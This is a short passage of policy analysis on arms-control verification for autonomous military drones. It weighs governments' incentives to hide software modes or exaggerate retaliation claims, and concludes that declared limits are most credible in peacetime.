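If a government would lose four times as much from being caught as it would gain from secrecy, it has an incentive to cheat whenever the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. The chance of discovering a hidden software mode could easily be that low, because the drone can obey its declared limits until the war starts. A government would find it harder to lie about the number of missiles on each drone if its rival could count them in photographs.

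To deter an attack, a government might also exaggerate, claiming that its drones respond with ten times the force they receive when the real factor is 0.8. A rival that believed the claim might expect any exchange to escalate out of control, and might strike much harder at the start.

Cheating is less tempting when both sides mainly want to avoid an accident. A government that secretly lets its drone break the declared distance limit on a peacetime patrol also endangers itself. Declared limits are therefore most credible in peacetime and perhaps in the early stages of a crisis. Once war begins, engineers should assume that only physical limits will constrain the enemy's systems.
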